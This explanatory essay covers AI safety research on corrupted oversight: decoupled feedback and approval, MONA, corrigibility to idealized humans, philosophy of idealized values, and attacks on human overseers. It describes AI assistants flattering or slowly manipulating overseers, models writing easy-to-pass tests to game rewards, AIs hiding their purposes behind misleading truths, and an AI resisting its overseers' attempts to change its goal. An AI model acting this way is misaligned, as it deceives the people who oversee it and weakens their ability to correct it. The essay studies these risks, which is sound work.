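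They proved that without further assumptions the AI can't reliably do well. Suppose the planner rates trams 9 out of 10 once the assistant has built them, and buses 6 once it has built those. If any rating is compatible with any true value, the ratings may be accurate, or the trams could really deserve 0 and the buses 10, or the trams 10 and the buses 0. The assistant sees the same ratings in every case, so it has to behave the same way in each.

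Suppose the AI builds trams with probability p. Compared with the best choice, it loses an average of 10p points if only buses are any good and 10(1 − p) if only trams are. One of these losses is always at least 5, and tossing a coin makes both exactly 5. By the theorem, the worst-case loss of any strategy the AI uses is at least half the largest loss that any strategy could suffer, however much more data of the same kind it gets.

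It can help to let the AI learn about one situation while it is in another. This is what decoupled feedback means. In the example, the planner could rate both systems under each of three conditions:

| When she is asked | Trams | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant has argued for either | 4 | 7 |
| After a year of its arguments for trams | 9 | 7 |
| After a briefing by independent engineers | 4 | 7 |

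If the assistant knows that the first condition is safe, it can use her ratings from that condition and ignore the others. If it knows only that at most one condition corrupts her, it can go with the majority and rate trams at 4.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the AI can learn the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one either from a state it knows is safe or, when at most q states are corrupt, from more than 2q states. In the second case, more than q observations are accurate and therefore agree, while at most q can agree on a wrong answer.

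Idealization is meant to give designers a state that they have good reason to believe is safe, such as that of a planner in a quiet room whom no contractor has reached. In that state, she can judge the situations in which she would be corrupted. But the theorem assumes that a safe state exists and doesn't show how to find one. It also assumes that someone in a safe state judges correctly, whereas a real planner might be uncorrupted but badly informed. And if the description of a situation is itself an attack, reading it could make her state unsafe.

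The value of q must also stay within its limit, and asking more copies of the planner doesn't help with that if they have all read the same persuasive bid.

### Asking about an action the AI didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the AI chooses two actions independently. It carries out one and asks the overseer how much she approves of the other. Training then makes the AI more or less likely to choose the action it asked about.

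Suppose the assistant can either give the planner an honest report, which deserves an approval rating of 6, or flatter her, which deserves 2. Flattery also puts her in a good mood, which adds 5 to any rating she gives. In ordinary training, she rates what the assistant has just done. Honesty gets 6 and flattery gets 7, so the assistant learns to flatter.

| Action taken | Her rating of honesty | Her rating of flattery |
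|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 6 | 2 |
| Flattery | 11 | 7 |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 8.5 | 4.5 |

With decoupled approval, honesty is rated 4 points higher, which is exactly how much better it is. The planner's good mood still raises her ratings, but it raises both by the same amount, because the assistant chooses the action it asks about independently of the one it takes.

In symbols, let b be the action the AI asks about, A(b) the approval it deserves, and c(a) whatever the action actually taken, a, adds to the rating. If π(b) is the AI's current probability of choosing b, the average training update is

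E[∇log π(b) · (A(b) + c(a))] = E[∇log π(b) · A(b)].

The c(a) term disappears because a and b are independent and ∇log π(b) averages to zero. Uesato and colleagues proved that their methods give the AI the right incentives for a class of corruptions like this one, both during training and at its end. The method also worked in simulated 3D environments where the AI could tamper with its feedback.

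The guarantee depends on how flattery changes the planner. Suppose it makes her value flattery itself, rather than just cheering her up, and while under its influence she rates honesty at 2 and flattery at 10. Honesty now averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and flattery averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Decoupling no longer protects her, because the corruption affects her opinion of what the assistant asks about.

A later method deals with manipulation that unfolds over several steps. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained AI systems to maximize an overseer's approval of each step, based on how useful she expected it to be, and did not reward them for what happened afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but training on each step separately largely prevented this.

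An assistant trained in this way would get no reward now for making the planner easier to persuade later, which removes one incentive to give her slanted arguments for a year. It could still be rewarded for a step that persuades her immediately. It could also slant its arguments without any such incentive, if it had learned a biased view of ethics.

### Corrigible to someone who doesn't exist

Dai suggested that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety, because a corrigible assistant goes along with the person in charge even if something has corrupted that person's values. Christiano replied that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, and that real people in the real world may not be the best choice. Developers might prefer an idealized person, or people in a safe environment. Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce an AI that is corrigible to an idealized human, and Christiano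 answered "Yes".

He didn't explain how in that exchange, but his account of ordinary corrigibility suggests a way. Engineers train a system to answer questions, then build an assistant by repeatedly asking it what the assistant should do to be corrigible to a particular customer. They could name the idealized planner in that question instead of the real one. The engineers would still need other protection, such as security amplification.

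The idealized planner is hypothetical, so she can't give the assistant instructions or switch it off. The assistant has to work out how she would want it to treat the real planner. She would probably want it to keep the real planner informed and to stop when told to, because she would know that the assistant's guesses about her could be wrong. But if the assistant became confident that a contractor had corrupted the real planner, it might conclude that the idealized planner would want it to ignore the real planner's orders. The more readily it draws that conclusion, the less its corrigibility protects anyone from its mistakes.

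Christiano thinks that the right version of indirect normativity would, in a sense, give an AI reason to behave corrigibly, since the idealized person would want it to. But in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he warns that we can't infer from this how the AI would actually behave. Dai had raised a similar concern about the 2012 definition, whose complexity makes it hard to reason about. An AI has to reason from the definition to a decision, and a lot can go wrong before it works out that the idealized person would object.

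Suppose engineers tell a powerful assistant to do whatever the planner would want after a thousand years of thought. The assistant doesn't yet know what that is, so it looks for the fastest way to find out. It might test thousands of arguments on the real planner to see which ones change her mind, or take over the city's computers to model her better. The idealized planner would be appalled by both, but the assistant might realize this only after it had corrupted the real planner or made itself impossible to stop.

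Christiano answers that developers have to build corrigibility into the reasoning itself, no later than when the AI starts to work out what its goal implies. Iterated amplification is meant to do this by training the AI's way of thinking, whereas indirect normativity only supplies a goal and needs some other training method to make an AI pursue it. The planner could then avoid requesting a search for arguments that would change her mind, but only if she noticed when a harmless-sounding question would start such a search.

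## Would an idealized person's verdict deserve to be followed?

Suppose the assistant tells the transport planner that she would choose trams after a thousand years of undisturbed thought. She has studied the question and wants buses. Even if the prediction is right, she can ask why the opinion of someone who will never exist should count for more than her own.

This matters because Dai wanted an AI to put idealized people ahead of real ones. His example of an idealized person was a simulated brain in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other simulated people. He thought an AI that answers to such people should start estimating their wishes as soon as it can. It should also protect itself from the real people around it, who might become corrupt in ways it can't yet detect, and resist any attempt they make to change its ultimate goal. If the idealized verdict is no better than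 the real one, such an AI takes control away from people with no benefit.

### Why a better-informed self might know best

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, uses an example from Bernard Williams to explain why many philosophers look beyond what people actually want. A man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He would not want it if he knew what it was. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

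According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The philosopher Peter Railton refined this by asking what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 illustrate the difference in a 2013 article. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to look it up, but she can still advise her actual self to.

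In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to right and wrong, analyzing moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no stake in the matter, and is calm, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this line in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that Firth went too far.

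Critics object that nobody can know how an ideal observer would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people only need to predict the reaction, just as they can predict what a bat will do without echolocating themselves. If an act involves torture, we can be fairly sure that the observer would disapprove. This reply works well for easy cases, such as whether to remove the brakes from buses. It is less helpful for choosing between trams and buses, where well-informed people disagree.

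Ben-Moshe also doubts that the verdicts of a being so unlike us would bind or motivate us, and proposes a more modest observer based on Adam Smith's work. People learn to see themselves as others see them. They notice that real onlookers are often biased or badly informed, so they imagine one who is neither. Dai's simulated people are much closer to this observer than to Firth's. But an observer imagined by members of one society may share that society's blind spots. Slaveholders, for example, might imagine one who considers only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the observer must consider everyone the action affects.

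David Enoch, another philosopher, asks why anyone should idealize at all. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer Gwern, quotes his argument. Enoch argues that a watch with a fresh battery is a better guide to the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, even with a flat battery. Similarly, if the planner's attitudes determine what is good for her, it isn't obvious why her rested and well-informed attitudes should count for more than her present ones.

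The answer is easy when the planner has made a factual mistake. If she wants trams only because she wrongly believes they are faster, better information helps her get what she already wants. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, accepts this but points out that people usually expect idealization to do more, such as settle conflicts between a person's values. If the planner cares about both speed and the poorest districts, she could know every fact about the city and still not know which to prioritize when they conflict.

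### Can one mind weigh every life?

A judge with full information would also have to know what the alternatives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement makes the approach "unworkable". He thought that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The most plausible solution he could find was for the ideal self to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

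Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out Sobel's four objections to ideal selves:

- A person has a different ideal self at each point in her life, and these selves may disagree.
- Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the memory may be a poor basis for judging it.
- Recovering so many lives at once might drive her mad.
- After experiencing something close to perfection, she might think her actual self would be better off dead, much as we might view our own life after a severe brain injury.

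Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of not noticing them is also choosing which sensitivities to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be like a chameleon, with no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

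Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea is puzzling but doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible. Rosati's objections also concern only an adviser who knows everything about the options, so they may not apply to one who knows as much as the person herself is capable of knowing.

Gwern makes a similar reply to Sobel, whose argument assumes that the ideal judge must never make a mistake. No system of ethics could meet this standard, because a choice might depend, for example, on whether a computer program will ever stop, and no general method can determine that for every program. Without the assumption, the judge can work from incomplete information, as people do when they compare two careers.

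Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that a philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever that person's ideal self would advise needs the definition to work in every case, while an AI designer only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for the person. I think this is a good answer for a transport planner, who has to compare transit systems and not every life she could lead. But if the planner's idealized self can be wrong, an AI has less reason to follow that self's verdict against the real planner's wishes.

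Rosati also worried that a person might not care what her ideal adviser wants. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about who she wants to be, so an adviser who reflects those ideals needn't seem alien. Rosati herself allowed that the adviser can have authority if the adviser addresses the concerns that made the person want a better view.

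This still leaves verdicts that the facts permit but don't require. In an example from *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), a person's fully informed self converts to a religion and wants the actual person to do the same. Given what he has learned, the conversion is neither a mistake nor necessary, and the actual person may reasonably decline. Shemmer suggests that advice should count only if someone the person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it.

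### How the order of experiences can change the verdict

Two idealized planners could learn the same things and still disagree because they learned them in different orders. In an invented example, a planner's values lie on a scale from −10, where only total travel time matters, to +10, where only access for the poorest districts matters, and she starts at 0.

She then reads a study of how many hours a faster network would save, which pushes her towards −10. She also spends a month riding the first bus of the morning with night cleaners, which pushes her towards +10. Each experience moves her 4 points if she is undecided or already leans in that direction, but only 1 point if she leans the other way.

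| | Study first | Bus first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one experience | −4 | +4 |
| After both | −3 | +3 |
| After repeating both in the same order | −6 | +6 |

One planner builds for speed and the other for the poorest districts. More thought, in the form of repeating the experiences, widens the gap between them from 6 points to 12. Adding copies of the planner doesn't help if they all go through the experiences in the same order.

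The order matters only because she discounts whatever goes against her current view. If each experience always moved her by 4 points, she would end at 0 either way. One reply is that a proper idealization would remove this habit. That works if she looks at both columns and decides that the discounting was a mistake, but she may not think it was. After a month with the cleaners, she may feel that she finally understands what the travel-time figures leave out. Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about values for the bias to hide.

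One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would say that it had helped her see the truth. Someone designing her idealization has to decide whether it includes reading the book, and either choice affects the result.

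### When idealized selves disagree

The designer could run many versions of the planner along different paths and compare their conclusions. Horne argues that these versions may have very little in common. In his example, a woman named Greenie wants health, friends and an interesting life, and cares deeply about the environment. One of her ideal selves might be a marine biologist, another an investment banker who funds green technology, and a third a violent eco-terrorist. All three would be fully informed and have coherent values.

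She could follow whichever ideal self is most like her now. Horne objects that the reason for idealizing was that her present desires might be mistaken, so resembling her present self gives an ideal self no special authority. It is also unclear whether resemblance depends on how many of her values survive or on how strongly she holds them.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament instead, in which ideal selves from different times and paths vote and make trades. But the result can depend on the voting rule. Imagine that nine idealized planners rank three plans as follows:

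| Planners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trams | Express buses | Minibuses |
| 3 | Minibuses | Express buses | Trams |
| 2 | Express buses | Minibuses | Trams |

If only first choices count, trams win with four votes. If a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, express buses win with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. If the plan with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters switch to their second choice, minibuses beat trams by five votes to four.

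The planners could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too. The designer also has to choose who sits in the parliament. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a randomly selected parliament could have mostly insane members.

Some verdicts are less doubtful than others, even with this disagreement. If removing the brakes from the buses were a fourth option, all nine planners would rank it last, and it would lose under any of these rules. Carlsmith thinks such agreement can justify a good deal of deference, even if no single ideal self is the right one. An AI could treat a verdict as authoritative when almost every reasonable idealization supports it, and leave other decisions to the real planner.

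Following an idealized person's verdict still requires deciding which idealizations are reasonable. Carlsmith considers ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, then asks why not a hundred copies thinking for a billion. Asking the resulting person whether the process was good doesn't settle the question either. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, he might say afterwards that the brainwashing had shown him the truth.

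Some might argue that the planner should follow an idealized verdict anyway. If all her ideal selves would eventually agree, she gains by listening to them, and if they wouldn't, no answer is better than any other and she loses nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that this is true only if her values are still unsettled. If she is already convinced that the poorest districts should come first, she could give up something she cares about for the result of a fairly arbitrary process.

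Horne and Carlsmith both conclude that the actual person has to choose which ideal self to trust. Carlsmith treats his ideal selves as advisers. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

This is a sensible way for a person to live, but it creates a problem for AI oversight. The assistant consults the idealized planner because the real one may be corrupted, and a corrupted planner may choose an idealization that agrees with her. She could choose early, before any contractor has influenced her, but she would then be fixing the rules when she knows least about their consequences.

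### A judge who lacks experience

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical objection in discussion with Dai and Christiano. He said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from a safe place. His main example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Some people offered to waterboard him to see if he would change his mind, and he quickly did once he experienced it. Idealized people who have only thought about a situation from a safe place might make the same kind of mistake.

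Shah also mentioned charities that decide from a distance what poor people need. Dai worries that people judge badly in unfamiliar situations, and Shah pointed out that the real world would be unfamiliar to someone who had spent a long time in a shelter.

Christiano replied that the purpose of idealization is to let the person have whatever experiences she thinks would best lead her to correct views, without the limits that technology and competition impose on real people. Dai added that, unlike real people, she wouldn't have to face strange new inputs before she was ready. Shah withdrew the objection. He had thought she was sheltered to keep her from experiences that might corrupt her values, rather than to let her have them when she was ready.

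The reply is partly convincing, but the idealized planner still has to realize that she is missing something. Hitchens must already have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant, so he had no obvious reason to expect that undergoing it would teach him more. If the planner chooses her own experiences, she also chooses their order, which in the earlier example determined whether she built for speed or for the poorest districts. Shah also noted that an idealized person might decline to be waterboarded even if she needed the experience to judge what to do for the real person.

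### A judge with interests of her own

Christiano agreed that idealization might unavoidably "break" a person in some other ways. Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in the same debates, had pointed out that she might conclude she is probably in a simulation and behave differently. She might then give whatever answer she thinks the people running it want to hear, or decide that a city she can't visit doesn't matter.

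The designers could tell her the truth from the start. She would then know why they were asking her about trams and whom her answer would affect. But she would also know that a powerful AI was going to act on her answer, which would give her an opportunity to bargain.

Dai worries that the idealized planner might use this opportunity for herself. If selfishness is among the values people would settle on after reflection, she may care more about her simulated self than about the real one. She might want the city's money spent on computers to keep her simulation running. This could be a problem even if nobody ever runs the simulation, because an AI that predicts her verdict would predict that request too.

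Railton's account faces the same difficulty, since it relies on a fully informed self to want good things for the actual one. Shemmer imagines a fully informed adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and one of hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the adviser perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the account was supposed to define.

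Circularity matters less to an engineer, who doesn't need to define what is good for the planner. The engineer can start with a kind person and ask her to answer on the real planner's behalf, but has to judge who is kind and whether that kindness would last through a thousand years of simulated life.

### What a quiet room leaves in place

Idealization removes much of what makes real overseers unreliable. The idealized planner doesn't have to approve a command late on a Friday, nobody can threaten her job, and the construction firm's AI can't reach her. But she starts with the real planner's values, habits of reasoning and blind spots. If the real planner believes that a contractor with five late projects is due for an on-time one, the idealized planner will believe it too until something prompts her to question it.

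Another participant in the discussion with Dai described idealized people as essentially real people who behave better because of where they are and because outsiders can't influence them. They have the same vulnerabilities as anyone else, which could affect them again if they left. They could be worse judges than real people if the model of their brain is inaccurate.

Bad values can also survive reflection. One of Carlsmith's examples is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most idealizers would follow her wish and remove the cruel desire, though Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically take priority. A person who is content with her cruelty has no such wish to appeal to. If a person's good depends only on what she would want after reflection, some people might coherently want others to suffer, and a thousand quiet years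 of thought needn't change that. The choice of person therefore matters as well as the conditions she thinks in.

### Reflection or instinct as the safety check

Whether long deliberation would correct the faults she starts with depends on how reliable reflection is. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter disagreed, arguing that reflection is "divergent and unsafe" and that instincts keep it in check. The commenter gave the example of someone whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

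Dai replied that people can't trust their instincts in situations as strange as the computer game whose creatures may be sentient. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to reflect better, perhaps with AI's help. He wanted instinct and reflection to keep each other in check.

A thousand years of thought might upset this balance. The idealized planner would still have her instincts, since a simulated brain has the original's reactions, but she would have centuries to argue herself out of them, and with good enough technology she could remove them. HCH avoids some of this because every copy starts with the planner's ordinary reactions. But if each copy sees only a small piece of the reasoning, none may see enough of a terrible plan to recoil from it.

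Shah doubted that anyone could design a process that reliably works out what is good, because people have tried for thousands of years without reaching much consensus. Dai answered that those years contain a tiny fraction of the thinking that the universe could support. He also thought researchers had put little effort into understanding what people are doing when they do philosophy. If they understood that, they might teach an AI to do philosophy well, and the AI could work out what is good without depending on the reflection of people who may be corrupted. Dai thought this might be feasible, but that someone would probably build an unsafe AI first.

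Carlsmith trusts his idealized selves less as they become stranger. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons no human could understand. He feels more drawn to a world full of happy puppies. He has more trust in a "ghost" version of himself who can go anywhere and watch anything for as long as he likes but is not much smarter than he is now. By the same reasoning, the planner could defer quite readily to herself after a quiet month with independent engineers and a few early bus rides. She has less reason to defer to the person she would become after a thousand years, although that person would have had time to correct many more mistakes.

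## Do these safeguards stop value corruption or only narrow exploits?

These safeguards mostly stop narrow exploits. Splitting up an overseer's work protects her from inputs that cause her to make mistakes, but it does little against influences she comes to agree with. Idealized deliberation can undo some value corruption if the designer has a reliable record of what the overseer valued before the corruption began.

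### Four threats to the planner

Suppose the transport planner faces four threats in one year:

- A bid for the tram tunnel contains a phrase that makes her approve whatever she is reading.
- The contractor's AI sends her a convincing but false argument for signing before the ground survey is finished.
- Her own assistant flatters her for months while steering her towards the view that only total travel time matters.
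- A software company offers to test timetables on a million simulated passengers, so detailed that they may be able to suffer.

| Threat | Small pieces | Idealized planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trick phrase | Usually stop it | Usually stops it, if copies of her can check one another |
| False argument | Stop it if the mistake shows up in one step or in a summary | Stops it if more time or knowledge would reveal the mistake |
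| Months of flattery | Protect the copies who write the advice but not the planner who reads it | Stops it if the model of her predates the flattery |
| New moral question | Offer little help | Gives her time to think, but no assurance that she will get it right |

Splitting the bid into small pieces stops the trick phrase because no copy of the planner reads it whole. An idealized planner might read it, but she can take precautions. In Christiano's 2012 version, she could have one copy of herself open the bid while others watch. If that copy suddenly approves a ruinous contract, the others will know something is wrong, because the phrase hasn't affected them. A simulated planner with no copies would fall for it.

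The false argument is harder to stop. Suppose the argument is that delay always costs more than a mistake, and the evidence is figures from projects where the ground turned out to be sound. Copies who each check one step may notice that the figures leave out the other projects. An idealized planner could spend a month reading about tunnels that flooded, without any contractor choosing what she reads. But if she has to judge the whole bid, she will read the argument too. Both safeguards depend on her still seeing the missing projects as a reason for doubt. If the argument has also persuaded her that caution is cowardly, more checking may not help.

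No single flattering message does any harm. "You have a better feel for this network than anyone" is pleasant to read and may even be true. The copies who help write the advice start with no memory of the past few months, so flattery can't build up in them as it does in the planner. The idealized planner never had those conversations either, and an assistant that answers to her has a reason to stop flattering the real one. This is the clearest advantage of idealization over small pieces. But a model of her based on last month's conversations would include the effects of the flattery, and an older model would leave out what she has rightly learned since.

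In the case of the simulated passengers, nobody attacks the system or makes a false statement. One copy of the planner might work out how many passengers the test needs, and another how much detail makes it accurate, without either of them wondering whether the passengers can suffer. Even if a copy does ask, the group still doesn't know the answer. An idealized planner could think about it for years, but the assistant would have to predict her conclusion with very little evidence. It could at least predict that she would want to think about it before simulating a million passengers who might suffer, so idealization may still give the assistant a reason to wait.

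### Attacks that testers don't recognize

Christiano's proposed search for attacks would check whether simple inputs are safe, but testers can report only the failures they recognize. An attack makes an overseer stop judging cooperatively. *Universality and security amplification* defines cooperative behaviour as being honest, offering helpful information and following instructions. A copy of the planner who now cares only about total travel time can still do all of this. Her honest answers to the other copies reflect her new values, so the group's advice changes even though every copy is still cooperating.

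Saunders's examples of attacks in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* include misleading philosophical arguments. But he, too, describes a corrupted overseer as one who tries to sabotage the system. An overseer who sincerely tries to help but is mistaken about what would help doesn't fit that description.

This greatly weakens the evidence from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a fraction p of random queries corrupt a tester's values, and testers notice this with probability d. If they report no attacks in n queries, the rule of three limits p to about 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. If testers notice only one value-corrupting query in a hundred, 100 million queries without a reported attack support a complexity of about 18 bits instead of 25. If they never notice, the search sets no limit at all.

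Researchers could do better by comparing each tester's value judgements after a query with the same tester's judgements before it, or with those of a colleague who hasn't seen it. This would reveal changes that the tester doesn't consider a problem. But the same comparison would also detect a change in a tester who had spent a month riding the first bus with night cleaners, so someone would still have to decide whether a change was corruption or learning.

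A commenter on Dai's work argued that the idea of attacks on human values faces a dilemma. If people can't recognize such attacks, there is no hope of defending against them. If they can, their complete values already protect them, and an AI that understood those values well would have the same protection. However, a person may recognize an attack beforehand but not afterwards, as with the planner's year of slanted conversations. An AI could use the planner's earlier judgement only if it had reason to trust it over her present one.

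Another commenter asked how a value system could be wrong by its own standards. Dai didn't have a precise answer, but he suggested that values apply to people's mental models of the world, and that the parts of the mind that build those models can also fail. An ineffective charity, for example, may exploit the part that estimates how much good a person is doing. He also thought some values, such as those caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain, are more arbitrary than others. The charity example is a narrow exploit, since a donor who learned how little the charity achieved would probably stop giving. Deciding which deeper values are arbitrary takes philosophical judgement, which an attacker may also have influenced.

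The same difficulty affects Christiano's idea of a fixed point, an argument that still persuades the overseer however many times she reviews her own reasoning. He doubts that such an argument would count as a weakness. A good review should expose a narrow exploit, but the overseer may still endorse a corrupted value after seeing how she came to hold it. Surviving every review is therefore good evidence that an argument isn't a narrow exploit, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't corrupted her values.

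An earlier version of the planner would make a better reviewer, and meta-execution keeps such versions. She could read a short record such as "After a year of discussion, I no longer give extra weight to the poorest districts" and say whether she would want to undergo that change. This test could catch slow persuasion by the assistant, but it could also reject a change for the better, because she hasn't yet had the experiences that would justify it.

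### The people who train an AI and the people it serves

Christiano distinguishes two roles for humans in his approach. In training, overseers teach the AI to reason in a corrigible way, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it directly. The finished AI then helps a user, such as the planner, get what she "really" wants, and only she can supply the information about what that is.

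Engineers can protect the trainers by choosing careful people, teaching them about known dangers, replacing them when they are tired and showing them only small pieces of text. If theorists one day explain corrigible reasoning precisely enough, developers may not need human trainers at all. But developers can't replace the planner with a specially trained supervisor, because the AI is supposed to help her pursue what she wants for the city.

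Shah hoped that training the supervisors could do more. If each AI learned from people who thought carefully about new technology, it might judge whether humanity was ready for an invention before providing it. In the case of the simulated passengers, this could help a great deal, because the assistant would raise the moral question before running the test. Dai replied that such supervisors would hold enormous power, which might corrupt them, and that training that reliably prevented this would be hard to design. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the idea.

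Dai also asked whether the "basin of attraction" argument still holds if the trainer and the user are different people. Christiano pictured the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to Google's website. He conceded that the AI would probably be imperfectly corrigible to customers because the engineers' motives are imperfect. Dai pointed out that a company wouldn't let a customer modify the AI or read its source code, so "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" might describe the AI better.

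Splitting text into small pieces protects the people in training much better than it protects the user. When the planner asks for advice, a group of copies might produce it without any copy seeing more than a phrase, but she then reads all of it. At 40 messages a day, she would read about 10,000 in a working year. Showing her only one short phrase at a time would make the assistant nearly useless, because she needs to compare whole plans and understand the reasons behind them.

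Protecting the trainers still helps her indirectly, because an AI that learned from people with sound judgement is less likely to flatter her or give her slanted arguments. But if the trainers share a blind spot, such as trusting one kind of moral argument too much, the AI may learn it from them even if nobody attacks them. Her own assistant's training also doesn't control what the construction firm's AI sends her.

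### Assistants that follow instructions

Developers may simply build AI systems that do what their users tell them. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), AI safety researcher Seth Herd calls this the main goal developers are pursuing in practice. He had become less confident that it would be easy but more confident that developers would try it, so he wants researchers to find its likely failures before anyone builds an AI with general human-level abilities.

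Herd has suggested a simple defence against manipulation, in which the user tells the AI that its most important instruction is not to manipulate her, then asks what it understands manipulation to mean so that they can agree on a definition. This should stop an obedient assistant from deliberately tricking her. But a year of honest, clear and slightly one-sided conversation might not count as manipulation under their definition. She could also withdraw the instruction if she came to prefer one-sided conversations.

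One objection to Herd's approach is that an AI must already understand the user's values to follow her instructions well, because it has to do what she means. Perfect instruction-following might then amount to having her values. Herd thinks giving an AI the right values would be much harder, partly because people would first have to work out what they want. He prefers to first build an AI that follows instructions, then use its help with the harder problem. But if the user's values change along the way, the help she asks for will change too.

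In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Christiano described a test for deliberate manipulation in which he would ask his AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said it was trying to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would probably reveal inconsistencies unless it built a web of lies, which would be a much more obvious failure of corrigibility. Armstrong replied that an AI with a hidden purpose could give a true but misleading answer, such as that it was helping the user write a will as its programming specified. He also argued that no list of forbidden tactics would be enough if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation.

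The test is better suited to hidden intentions than to honest mistakes, such as those of an assistant that believes its own slanted arguments.

It also matters which version of the user the AI serves. Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should answer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. Christiano chose the user as she is now, because otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. Dai replied that the basin then moves whenever the AI changes the user's values, so being inside it is less reassuring than it sounds. Christiano accepted this, and said he wants the AI to influence her values only in ways she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected in the normal way. Dai worried that the user might have only a vague idea of what she wants here, in which case the AI's own habits would determine the result.

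In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an AI whose only goal is to help its "principal", the person in charge, understand, guide and correct it. The AI would accept shutdown and changes to its goals, and would ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. They avoid giving it other values because those could become reasons to resist correction.

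Their training examples show how far the deference goes. In one, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history. They label this behaviour incorrigible because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's control over it. In another, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and its response counts as a failure because it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. By the same standard, if a corrupted planner ordered her AI assistant to cancel the only bus to a poor district, the assistant could warn her about the effects and check that she meant it, but would then have to comply.

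Potham and Harms also propose certifying principals, auditing their decisions and adding technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal says. They want researchers to test whether such an AI gradually manipulates or disempowers its principal. These measures address much of what could go wrong, but certification only shows what a principal is like at the time of the test. Regular retesting might catch later changes, unless the examiners use the same AI assistants and have changed in the same way.

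In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms called his plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down AI research would be much wiser. He also said that essentially no one had tested the idea in practice.

A more formal approach makes the user's protection part of the definition of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". They define a variant called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. The definition is the right place for this requirement, but a developer would still have to determine which influences are inappropriate, and the planner's assistant would need that distinction every day.

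### How much to distrust human judgement

Christiano and Dai agree that some inputs make people behave badly, but they disagree about how much follows from this. Christiano asked what the comparison with adversarial examples adds, because the remedies for people seem quite different from those for image classifiers. Dai answered that it should make researchers trust human judgement much less and expect the problem to be much harder. Christiano called theirs a mild, quantitative disagreement about which problems are most important and easiest to make progress on. He supported work on protecting human values but thought he was better placed to work on AI that tries to do what people want.

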